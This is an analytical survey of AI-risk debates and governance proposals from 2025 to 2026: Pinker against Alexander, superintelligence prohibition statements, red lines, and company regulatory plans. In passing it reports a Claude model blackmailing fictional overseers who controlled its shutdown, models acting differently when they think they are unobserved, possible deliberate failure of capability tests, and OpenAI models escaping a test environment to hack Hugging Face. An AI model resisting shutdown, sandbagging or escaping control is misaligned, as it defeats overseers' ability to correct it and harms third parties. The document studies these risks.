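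In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts much more of their picture. He allows that AI may have alien motivations but argues that it could still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". An accountant with very strange private values, for example, can still be honest with the company's money. In his view, developers need only a system that does its work and doesn't try to take over in the situations it actually meets, whereas a system that was going to rule the world forever would need almost perfect values. Developers could then use the safe system to help make the next generation safe.

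Carlsmith lowers the standard that alignment must meet, which makes success more likely, but he doesn't remove the problem of an AI's first real opportunity to seize power. Employers have watched many accountants handle real money, but nobody has watched an AI system that could seize power. Carlsmith has since joined Anthropic, which he mentions in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025), adding that he wrote the essay before he joined.

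### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker had criticised fears of superintelligence since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that debates reward clever insults more than truth, and set out four arguments in writing. Alexander answered on 6 October, calling Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Pinker published a far longer reply in November.

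Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In a 2023 interview quoted in *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI Feb 2023*, he said we would "probably always" have devices that beat humans at some challenges and not others.

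Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that models will eventually surpass humans. He also cites Pinker's past doubts about language models against him. In 2022 the two discussed whether larger models would solve problems such as adding one trophy to two on a table, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Later models answered such questions easily.

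AI could keep improving without ever reaching human ability, for example if each model closed half of the remaining gap. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good reason to think it will do so just below human level. This, his best argument, shifts the burden of proof to anyone who is confident that AI won't pass human ability, though it doesn't show when AI will.

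He also answers the complaint about treating intelligence as a single quantity. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. AI models that translate better also tend to write better sonnets and make better political forecasts. This may simply be because newer models have more data and computing power for everything. The cause hardly matters for forecasting, since the next model will probably have more of both.

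Pinker is still right that some knowledge requires experiments. Thought alone can't reveal how a new drug affects patients over ten years. Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* describes an email discussion with Pinker that grew out of a related idea, that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. But an AI can be dangerous without knowing everything. The AI in "AI 2027" has to wait for experiments and factories, and it still wins.

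### Their quarrel over motives and engineering

Pinker's argument about motives resembles Andreessen's. He says people want power because they evolved in competition with one another, whereas engineers design AI. In the 2022 discussion reported in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". One reader replied that Pinker hadn't understood the argument he was attacking. Russell and colleagues had made that argument, known as instrumental convergence, about shutdown and resources.

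*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, summarises Alexander's answer to Pinker as the claim that a machine can have goals its builders didn't intend. Pinker is right that nobody should expect machines to have the ambitions of a male ape. But a system can resist correction without those ambitions, and developers' intentions matter less if training doesn't reliably carry them out.

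Pinker argues that people build technology in steps, testing and fixing it as they go, so they would never release a machine that could destroy the world by following a badly worded order. He calls the best-known example, an AI that turns human bodies into paperclips, preposterous. He also argues in *Enlightenment Now* that a system clever enough to outwit humanity would be clever enough to know what people meant. It probably would, but it could know what people meant and still pursue a different goal.

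Pinker's better point is that AI depends on people to make its chips and electricity. According to Robbins, Alexander replies that people will hand over control of these, and "AI 2027", which Alexander helped write, describes how this could happen. In that scenario, the AI Consensus-1 doesn't attack until people have built it a robot economy. Pinker's safeguard would therefore last only until people automated those industries, which they would have strong commercial reasons to do.

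In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) criticizes the forecasts. He quotes the race ending and jokes that 2027, its most likely year, was about six weeks away. The joke is a weak test of the forecast, because a forecaster who names 2027 as the single most likely year can still think a later date more likely than not. Pinker also notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, and dismisses such numbers as "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins highlighted. In a 2023 comment, reproduced in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people who fear AI build long chains of dubious assumptions.

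Multiplying the probabilities of the steps does make any single story unlikely. It is weaker evidence that extinction in general is unlikely, because a disaster could happen in several ways. Ten independent routes with a 2% chance each would give a total chance of about 18%. Nobody knows the real figures, so Pinker is right to distrust precise estimates. But a government that ignores the risk has also made an estimate. Whether a delay would save lives depends heavily on that estimate, so it matters whether someone's vague sense of the risk is closer to 20% or 0.1%.

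Robbins's satire makes a serious point about policy. Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated, and neither wants to ban it now. Pinker's safeguards include making companies liable for harm. Alexander wants limits on computing power, and thinks that if alignment research fails, the remaining option is a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. He has also argued against one company or country stopping alone.

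### Observations that would tell them apart

Research speed is the most direct test of "AI 2027". If algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, the computing power needed for a given result halves about every nine months. Research at four times the normal speed would cut that to just over two months, and at fifty times to less than six days. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks to prevent such speedups. The share of code that AI writes is a much worse measure, because a company can automate nearly all of its coding and still have to wait for experiments.

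If hospitals, courts and power companies let AI make consequential decisions without a person's approval within a year or two of a new model's release, Narayanan and Kapoor have underestimated how fast institutions adopt AI. Employees' private use of chatbots is weaker evidence, because a person still makes the decision. Layoffs are also ambiguous, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

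Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that researchers can test directly. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Pinker's view of intelligence supports the forecasting prediction, since so much depends on information that nobody has. A large and lasting AI lead in either area would count against both accounts, and superhuman persuasion would also weaken the assumption that people will keep control of what they hand over to AI.

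Yudkowsky and Soares's account is the hardest to test, because a system with hidden goals would behave well until it could overpower humans. Good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of good goals than it would be in a person, though it is still some evidence. Researchers can train a secret goal into a model and ask other teams to find it. Anthropic ran such an exercise in March 2025, and three of four teams succeeded. The fourth had no access to the model's inner workings or its training data. If teams keep succeeding as models become more capable, the argument that disaster is certain will weaken. If they start to fail, developers will have much less reason to trust a system that appears safe.

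## Calls to prohibit superintelligence, September 2025 to March 2026

Few people were likely to support Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty unless they shared the pair's near-certainty of disaster. On 22 October 2025, a month after their book came out, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which many more people could sign. It is a 30-word sentence with a short preamble. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and until the public strongly supports it.

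### What the prohibition covers, and for how long

The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that proves theorems no mathematician could prove doesn't qualify unless it also outperforms everyone at strategy, persuasion, engineering and nearly every other cognitive task. The institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), relaxes this to "most cognitive tasks". A system that outperformed everyone at 60% of tasks would therefore be prohibited under the announcement's wording but not under the Statement's.

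The 2023 pause letter would have stopped the next big training run at any leading laboratory for at least six months. The Statement would not have taken any existing product off the market, but its prohibition has no end date and would continue until both conditions hold. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the Statement, argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that this should bother sceptics very little, because if superintelligence is many years away, as they believe, a reasonable version of the ban would hold up almost nothing until then.

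In 2023 the institute wanted laboratories and independent experts to write the safety rules, and governments to step in if the companies couldn't agree to pause. The Statement leaves the decision to scientists and the public, without specifying which scientists, which country's public, or who would judge their opinions. Because scientific agreement and public support are separate conditions, the public could reject a superintelligence that every expert considered safe, perhaps to protect jobs or because people thought it wrong to build one. Stuart Russell, who signed, said the Statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That describes the first condition well but not the second, since safety rules such as those for medicines don't usually require public support.

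### The list of signatories

In *Leading AI, business, and media figures call for a slowdown*, Davies counted more than 850 public figures among the signatories at launch. Mowshowitz soon saw 32,214 names, the Center for AI Safety later reported over 50,000, and the total has since reached 71,390, more than twice that of the pause letter. About 5,000 of those signatures come from the same petition on the campaign site Ekō.

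Hinton, Bengio and Russell gave the list of signatories scientific weight. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) also names Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim.

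The signatories could agree on the sentence because it names no particular harm, and the preamble lists several, from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction. Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary", because more limited tools could cure diseases. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising, neither of which requires superintelligence. The signatures are good evidence that these people oppose the race, but they don't show which danger each person believes in. The institute wanted to create "common knowledge" that many prominent people opposed a rush to superintelligence. On the same day as the statement, it released a poll in which 64% of Americans agreed with them.

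Sam Altman, who had signed the extinction statement, did not sign the call to prohibit superintelligence. Neither did Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, although Davies quotes him saying that "we shouldn't be inventing it" until we can prove it safe. The extinction statement had not committed Altman to any policy, but signing this call would have meant asking governments to outlaw one of his company's goals.

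Two weeks after the launch, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that Suleyman wanted to build a superintelligence that served humanity. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he promised to stop work on any system with "the potential to run away from us". His pledge would leave Microsoft to judge when a system had reached that point, a decision the Statement would take away from the company.

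### Whether anyone could define or enforce the ban

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the Statement counterproductive and silly. According to Mowshowitz, Ball argued that any actual policy to carry it out "would not feel nice to sign". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter.

Scott Alexander replied that people can declare a shared value first and work out specific plans afterwards. Max Tegmark, who later debated Ball on Liron Shapira's podcast, gave the example of campaigners who demanded an end to child labour before anybody had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Another difference also favours Ball, because a law that removes only half the children from factories still does a lot of good, while a ban that stops half the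 companies trying to build superintelligence may only change who builds it.

A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has supplied the missing detail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how a coalition led by the United States and China could enforce such a ban:

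1. It would forbid training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and approve and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>.
2. It would find existing AI chips through sales records, power use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory.
3. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors at the sites would check whether the chips were training new models or running old ones.
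4. It would restrict research into better algorithms, as Yudkowsky and Soares also propose.

The plan is a serious answer to the objection that nobody could enforce a ban. Sixteen such chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would need about five years to reach the main limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a small hidden cluster couldn't break it quickly. But that limit is about a twentieth of the outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute. The pause letter would have allowed new models as powerful as GPT-4, so this prohibition would be stricter than the pause from its first day.

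Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and setting it too high could be disastrous. Their reason is sensible, but it undermines Mowshowitz's reassurance that for years a ban would hold up almost nothing. A government that waits until a system is obviously close to superintelligence may act too late, but leaving a wide margin will stop a lot of ordinary AI development. People could keep using existing models under the plan, but many signatories probably did not realise that they might be asking for an early halt to new ones.

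A ban in one country would also achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American halt, and that if both countries halted, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. They admit that the political will for a worldwide agreement doesn't exist.

### Whether the conditions could ever be met

One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, ever had both scientific consensus and public support before people built it. Medicines and nuclear power stations do have to be proven safe in advance, but a regulator judges them against a written standard and can approve them even if some scientists object.

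Whether "broad scientific consensus" is out of reach depends on a threshold that nobody has set. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI surpassed people at every task. If consensus meant a majority who put the risk below 10%, it already existed in 2023, though hardly anyone would call a 9% risk safe. If it meant that 95% of researchers put the risk below 1%, a small group of pessimists could keep the ban in place for decades.

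Ball worried about the Statement's effect on research. He said he would have kept quiet if it had said "we shouldn't do this ever", but he didn't see how existing work could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed, was surprised because he had thought the conditions were a concession to people like Ball. Ball's worry is reasonable if researchers must study very capable systems to learn how to control them. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once such a system exists, and a strict ban would rule out that period. Bengio hopes instead that scientists can work out in advance how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people". If they can, the ban could end without anyone first building superintelligence.

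Mowshowitz doesn't think anybody can prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for a very low risk. That standard is more workable, but a government would still have to choose the acceptable level of risk and appoint someone to measure it. Otherwise there is no procedure for deciding whether the ban's conditions for ending have been met, which makes the ban more likely to become permanent.

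### Who would hold the power

Mowshowitz reported that Ball and Krishnan feared a worldwide ban would require "a global organization with essentially unchecked power", which they thought worse than letting development go ahead. Mowshowitz did not accept that these were the only options, and another participant pointed out that countries ban unsafe technologies without creating a central authority.

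Scher and colleagues' agreement would start with an Executive Council of two members, the United States and China. They concede that the agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the present course creates more. The council's power would at least be limited to AI, much as international inspectors examine nuclear plants without governing the countries that own them.

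AI is harder to contain in this way because better algorithms keep reducing the amount of computation it needs. Inspectors would eventually have to check ordinary offices as well as large data centres, or the coalition would have to suppress research into better algorithms. Either way, the objection gets stronger the longer a ban lasts. But going without a ban also concentrates power, since whoever controls the first superintelligence might face no effective check. Even in the happier ending of *AI 2027*, a small committee is left in charge of the world.

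### Banning uses and behaviours instead

A month before the Statement, on 22 September 2025, another group of campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. It asks for bans without defining superintelligence. A red line is an internationally agreed prohibition on something too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The signatories urge governments to agree on a set of red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

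Some of the suggested red lines would bar people from certain uses of AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others would bar AI systems from certain actions whatever their users want, such as copying or significantly improving themselves without permission, or helping anyone make a biological weapon. The campaign offers these only as examples and endorses none of them, which made the call easy to sign. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The Chinese AI company Z.ai signed as an organisation.

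In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the American military. Within days OpenAI had won its own military contract, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026). A customer who dislikes one company's limits can try another, so the campaign wants limits that bind every company.

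Red lines could affect existing products much sooner than a ban on superintelligence, although they sound milder. The campaigners' article on the OECD's website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, explains how they would work. Regulators would first define each line precisely enough to test. "Self-replication" is fairly easy to define, because a system either copies itself or doesn't, but "power-seeking" is much harder, since an assistant that asks for a faster computer may just need one for its task. Developers would then have to show, before release, that their system won't cross the line. The campaigners doubt that developers of current language models could do this, writing that "probably they cannot".

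A rough calculation supports that answer. A developer who tests a model on 3 million randomly chosen requests and finds no violations can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a million. A model that answers a billion requests a day could still produce 1,000 violations daily. Real use is also riskier than a random test, because some users deliberately search for wording that defeats the safeguards. A regulator who insisted on strong proof might have to take today's chatbots off the market, while accepting weaker evidence would make the rule much closer to the companies' existing safety policies.

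Governments had made little progress by September 2026. In *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed a declaration by 22 countries that AI must stay under human control, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre asked each country to act on its own, for instance by excluding unsafe companies from its market and halting work on recursive self-improvement. A country can exclude companies without anyone else's consent, but the threat of exclusion is much stronger from a large market than from a small one.

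### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In early January 2026 about 90 people came to a meeting at a New Orleans hotel without knowing who else would be there. Nguyen reports that Tegmark had invited church leaders, trade unionists, conservative academics and organisers from the left of the Democratic Party. He and his colleagues invited nobody from the AI industry. At the Asilomar conference nine years earlier, future heads of AI companies had helped to shape the conference's principles. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Nguyen that corporate interests tend to take over such meetings through their size and money. Her colleague Aguirre thought the American government was now backing the AI companies, so each company's only real threat was the other companies.

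The result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), came out on 4 March with 33 principles, each supported by at least 94% of those at the meeting. One repeats the prohibition on superintelligence but requires scientists to agree that development "can be done" safely, whereas the Statement says "will be done". This weakens the condition, because scientists could agree that a safe method exists even if they expected a careless company to ignore it.

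Other principles would require an off-switch for powerful systems and forbid designs that improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. Many others concern harms people already report. Companies would have to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal users, label AI-generated content, and stop exploiting children's emotional attachment. Developers would be liable for defects, and executives could face criminal penalties if their systems caused catastrophic harm.

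The drafters link the two kinds of danger through a "race to replace", in which AI first replaces people as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", then in most jobs, and finally in most decisions. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, parents' groups and the Congress of Christian Leaders could each see in this race something they were already fighting, and safety researchers could see how it might end in loss of control. The federation's president, Randi Weingarten, helped with the drafting and found that the institute's views resembled her union's own rules for AI in schools. She also had a tactical reason to join, since legislators who can ignore one union may be nervous of several unions allied with churches and conservatives.

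Some of the family groups also objected to the industry's ideas about humanity. In *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person". Gebru and Torres had attacked transhumanism from the left in 2023. The founders of effective accelerationism had given both sides some grounds for the charge by saying they had no particular allegiance to biological life.

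The link between the harms is convincing if people lose control gradually, handing over jobs and decisions one after another because competition leaves them little choice. The link is much weaker if the danger is a single system that escapes during testing, since better rules for children's chatbots would do nothing to prevent the escape. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the safety movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears.

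Some organisations also signed with reservations. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is tied to America's largest union federation, supported the "spirit" of the principles and added eight demands, including stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection. It warned against treating AI adoption as inevitable and stressed the technology's limitations, an unusual emphasis in a text that also prepares for superintelligence. The Project Liberty Institute said the provisions on liability and competition need more work, in the list of endorsers accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026).

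The drafters want to prohibit superintelligence and prevent concentrations of power, but they don't explain how to enforce the prohibition without concentrating power. They also want strict independent standards for developers and no AI monopolies, although expensive standards can drive out small competitors. A legislature could ease these conflicts, for instance by exempting small models or dividing enforcement among several bodies, but those are the details on which a teachers' union, a libertarian broadcaster and a safety researcher would be most likely to disagree.

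More than 900 individuals and 313 organisations have now endorsed the declaration. One of them is Suleyman, who had not signed the Statement at its launch and whose company was by then pursuing superintelligence. He might defend this by saying he wants a rule for everyone and will keep working until there is one. He could also argue that the system he has in mind would remain controllable, though under the declaration scientists and the public would make that judgement.

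## Competing programmes from company heads, January to August 2026

The organisers of the New Orleans meeting invited nobody from the AI industry, but the heads of the leading companies published their own programmes in 2026. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reduced their disagreement to whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind want outsiders to test the most capable models before release. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia worry more that a few companies or governments will control AI. All four make proposals that tend to suit the products their companies sell.

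### Amodei's five risks and his warning against "doomerism"

In "The Adolescence of Technology", published in January, Amodei asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world around 2027. He thinks a national security adviser should have five worries:

1. The newcomers might have hostile goals and be able to take over the world. Amodei calls these "autonomy risks".
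2. They might obey anyone, including terrorists who want help with mass killing.
3. A dictator or a company might use them to seize power.
4. Even if they were peaceful, they might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth.
5. Their inventions might change the world fast enough to destabilise it.

Amodei also warns against "doomerism", by which he means treating disaster as inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He believes some of the least sensible people attracted the most attention in 2023 and 2024, demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and provoked a backlash. He complains that by 2026 politicians were basing decisions on AI's opportunities, even though the danger was closer. The political mood did change, but the change had other possible causes, including a new government in Washington and the money AI was making.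 Amodei himself signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war.

On the first risk, he rejects the view that an AI system will simply do what its developers train it to do, citing Anthropic's experiments in which its model Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its off-switch. He also rejects the view that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power. He argues that people who hold it mistake a tidy argument about incentives for proof, and that models pick up many humanlike personalities from the text they learn from instead of pursuing one fixed goal. He claims only that training produces strange behaviour that nobody predicts, and that in a capable system some of it could be both persistent and destructive. A reader can accept this without accepting Yudkowsky and Soares's full argument, but it supports testing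 and monitoring much better than it supports a ban.

In January Amodei wanted governments to start with transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, which make companies publish their safety practices. He thought they should hold off on stricter rules until there was stronger evidence.

### From disclosure to the power to block a release

By June, Amodei thought there was enough evidence to justify binding rules. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models could endanger banks and infrastructure through cyberattacks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) called for rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would test the most capable models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The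 government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

Amodei's January essay gives a good reason to doubt such tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised during some evaluations that Anthropic was testing it. A test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could therefore pass. Tests of ability, such as whether a model can break into a network, are less vulnerable, though a model could fail one on purpose.

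The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay is more tentative about blocking releases and offers legislators several options. Under one, the government agency could act only if a company had skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified, biased or short of time or access, or if the company or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency's own opinion that a model was dangerous would not be enough. This would protect companies from political favouritism, but it would also make the evaluator's verdict close to decisive, giving companies a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

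OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, noted that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release, which leaves it with much less power than Amodei wants an evaluator to have.

In August, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Sacks predicted that models would queue for approval as Americans queue for driving licences at the DMV. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Its framework does exempt most of them, since it covers only developers that use more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on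 AI research.

The exemption answers Sacks on start-ups, but a company that has just outgrown it would spend a far larger share of its revenue on compliance than Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August. Kahn replies that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. This example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, though opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

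### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Similarly, AI companies would provide most of the new body's funding, and the federal government would oversee it. Hassabis told Axios that most board members should be independent and that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

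The table compares his plan with Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic's framework | Hassabis's plan |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Developers above set levels of training computation and of revenue or spending | Models above set scores on regularly updated benchmarks |
| Who assesses the models | Licensed or otherwise qualified evaluators, and perhaps eventually a government agency | The standards body, working with federal agencies and laboratories |
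| When assessment becomes compulsory | Within six months of the law's enactment | Once the assessments have proved "effective and robust" |
| What can happen to an unsafe model's developer | Fines, a ban on further releases or limits on existing models | No release of that model in the United States |

Companies would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, until the assessments had been shown to work. Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide that the assessments were good enough to become compulsory. He also wants to update them perhaps every quarter, so a company that disliked the system could always argue that the latest tests were unproven. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI* that Yoshua Bengio saw the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a precise timetable for ending the voluntary phase.

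Kahn also found reasons to worry about a regulator funded by the industry. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, although a consulting firm thought at least 13 deserved the label. An independent majority on the board would help, but the staff would still know that the industry paid for their work.

Hassabis's definition of a frontier model, which uses benchmarks, has one advantage over Anthropic's, which uses computation and spending. A developer that learns cheaply from a rival's model might build a dangerous model while staying below Anthropic's thresholds. Benchmarks would identify such a model because they measure what it can do. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on ability may eventually make more sense.

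Both plans apply mainly at the point of release, which can be too late. In July, during internal testing, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. A review 30 days before release would not have prevented this. Anthropic's framework goes a little further by requiring companies to report every six months on any much riskier models they use internally. The body Hassabis proposes could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

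Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised it. Even Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. The plan would burden Google, Hassabis's employer, fairly little, because the company can easily afford its share of the costs and Hassabis expects companies to find the "frontier" label prestigious. Rivals may approve of the plan because it is sensible or because it would be comfortable for all of them.

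### Kimi K3 and the letter on open weights

That same month the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Many people suspected that Moonshot had used distillation, training one model on another's outputs. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, promised to investigate whether Chinese companies were stealing American technology. President Xi Jinping presented China as a champion of open-source AI. Reports that American officials might restrict Chinese models alarmed companies that use or support open models.

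On 24 July a group of company heads published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and training data. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

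The first concerns cost. Open models let an organisation do routine work cheaply and pay frontier prices only for difficult tasks. If a hospital moved 90% of its AI work to a model that cost a tenth as much, its bill would fall by 81%.

They also argue that open models increase competition, because many companies can build on the same model and compete over chips, cloud services and applications. Amodei later replied that this only partly prevents power from concentrating, since training and running these models still takes a lot of computing power. His point is strongest for the biggest models, which few organisations can run on their own machines.

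An export-control order in June had just given the argument from customer control unexpected support. The Trump administration used the order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. A customer running a downloaded model would have kept access to it. Britain's government has since begun to assess how much losing access to American models would harm the country.

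Finally, the signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face, for example, used a Chinese open model against the July attack because the safeguards on American models hindered its response. The attacking models were closed, so the law firm Mishcon de Reya thought the incident counted against a "walled garden approach". The incident shows that a closed model can cause harm and an open one can help contain it, but attackers could also download the open model that Hugging Face used.

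The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once a developer has released the weights, it can't control them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Like the signatories of Mozilla's 2023 statement, they still think public scrutiny will make AI safer on balance. They are predicting that defenders will benefit more than attackers, which could be true for software but not for biology.

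Twenty-five organisations signed at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla, Hugging Face, Mistral and Andreessen's investment firm. By 27 July there were 77, according to PPC Land. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 six days later and noted that Amazon and OpenAI were among them. Many had a commercial reason to sign. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on, and Mistral and Hugging Face depend on open models. OpenAI's motive is less obvious, since it mainly sells closed models. Altman was also discussing with the White House tools for slowing AI development, so his company's signature doesn't show that he is firmly in favour of spreading AI.

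### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, said the missing names were more interesting than the ones on the list, The Next Web reported. Others accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business.

In Anthropic's reply of 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military domination or repression. He argues that this danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, because the worst model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army. His second fear is misuse and misalignment, where he thinks open models may be riskier. But he says that stopping American businesses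 from using Chinese models would not help, because law-abiding businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

He proposes three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese companies within a few months of the American frontier.
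- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo compulsory safety tests before release.

Amodei accepts the letter's points about access and customer control, and agrees that open weights increase competition for at least some uses. He rejects the claim that openness necessarily helps defenders. He fears that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

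His third measure could still amount to a ban on the most capable open models. Under Anthropic's June framework, assessors would judge a model "as deployed", taking its safeguards into account. A closed model with dangerous knowledge of biology might pass because the company blocks requests for that knowledge. The same model might fail as an open release because users could remove the safeguards. Amodei would base the decision on test results, and he mentions research on new training methods that might make open models safer. Even so, a company that wanted to publish a frontier model could reasonably fear that the model would never pass.

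Amodei's argument against restricting American businesses also applies to his own proposal. If a Chinese company publishes a model that fails an American test, a terrorist can still download it. He concedes that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons out of self-interest, which is plausible. Until it does, compulsory tests will mostly restrain companies that obey American law.

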